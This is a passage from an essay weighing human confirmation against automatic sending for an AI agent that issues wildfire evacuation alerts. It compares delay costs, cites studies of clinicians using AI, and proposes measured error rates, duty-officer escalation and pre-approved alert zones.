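All of these behaviours except the final report and the handover delay the alert, which can also kill people. A death in a fire because a warning came two minutes late is as irreversible as sending an alert. Designers may still favour caution because people notice a false alert immediately and blame someone for it, while nobody can identify the people who would have escaped with another minute's warning.

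The figures in the example make this objection stronger than it first appears. Confirming the final step is only 0.4 minutes faster on average than sending automatically, and the comparison ignores two delays that confirmation causes. If the employee is away from the screen 5% of the time and each absence delays the alert by 15 minutes, the average rises by 0.75 minutes. If the employee also holds back a correct alert 5% of the time and needs 10 minutes to resolve their doubts, it rises by another 0.45. The average is then 3.8 minutes, and sending automatically is faster.

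The county would still send eight fewer wrong alerts in 100, but it would lose about 10 minutes of warning time for each one prevented, since an extra 0.84 minutes per alert prevents 0.08 wrong alerts. Many officials would accept that, because a wrong alert can fill the only road out with people who were never in danger. If the agent improved until it made serious errors in only 2% of alerts, the same calculation gives a loss of about two hours for each wrong alert prevented, and the safeguard could become harmful.

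Evidence also suggests that people can make a capable system's results worse. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models alone named a relevant condition almost three times as often as the people using them. The researchers also cite two studies of professionals. In one, radiologists using AI read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and worse than the AI alone. In the other, doctors using a language model diagnosed patients only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

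This evidence weakens the case for confirmation less than it seems to, because in the medical scenarios the models working alone received a complete description written by doctors. An alert agent gets no such description during a fire, so the employee has to supply the facts, and may be the only one who knows that the bridge on Route 9 washed out last week.

The objection does show that a county should use its agent's measured error rate, not a general preference for human control, to decide how much confirmation to require. The county could measure that rate by replaying past emergencies, running the agent silently beside experienced staff, and comparing their alerts. About 150 correct alerts in a row would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%.

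Some of the delay is also avoidable. If the employee doesn't respond within a minute, the agent can call a duty officer authorized to confirm. Fire officials can draw lines on the map before the season starts and approve the alert for each zone in advance, so that the agent sends it automatically once a fire crosses the line. The sensors may be wrong about where the fire is, and a line drawn in May may be in the wrong place by October. But people who know the county and its fires would have made the decision with time to think, while the employee at 4:10 in the afternoon has only an hour's training and little time to decide.
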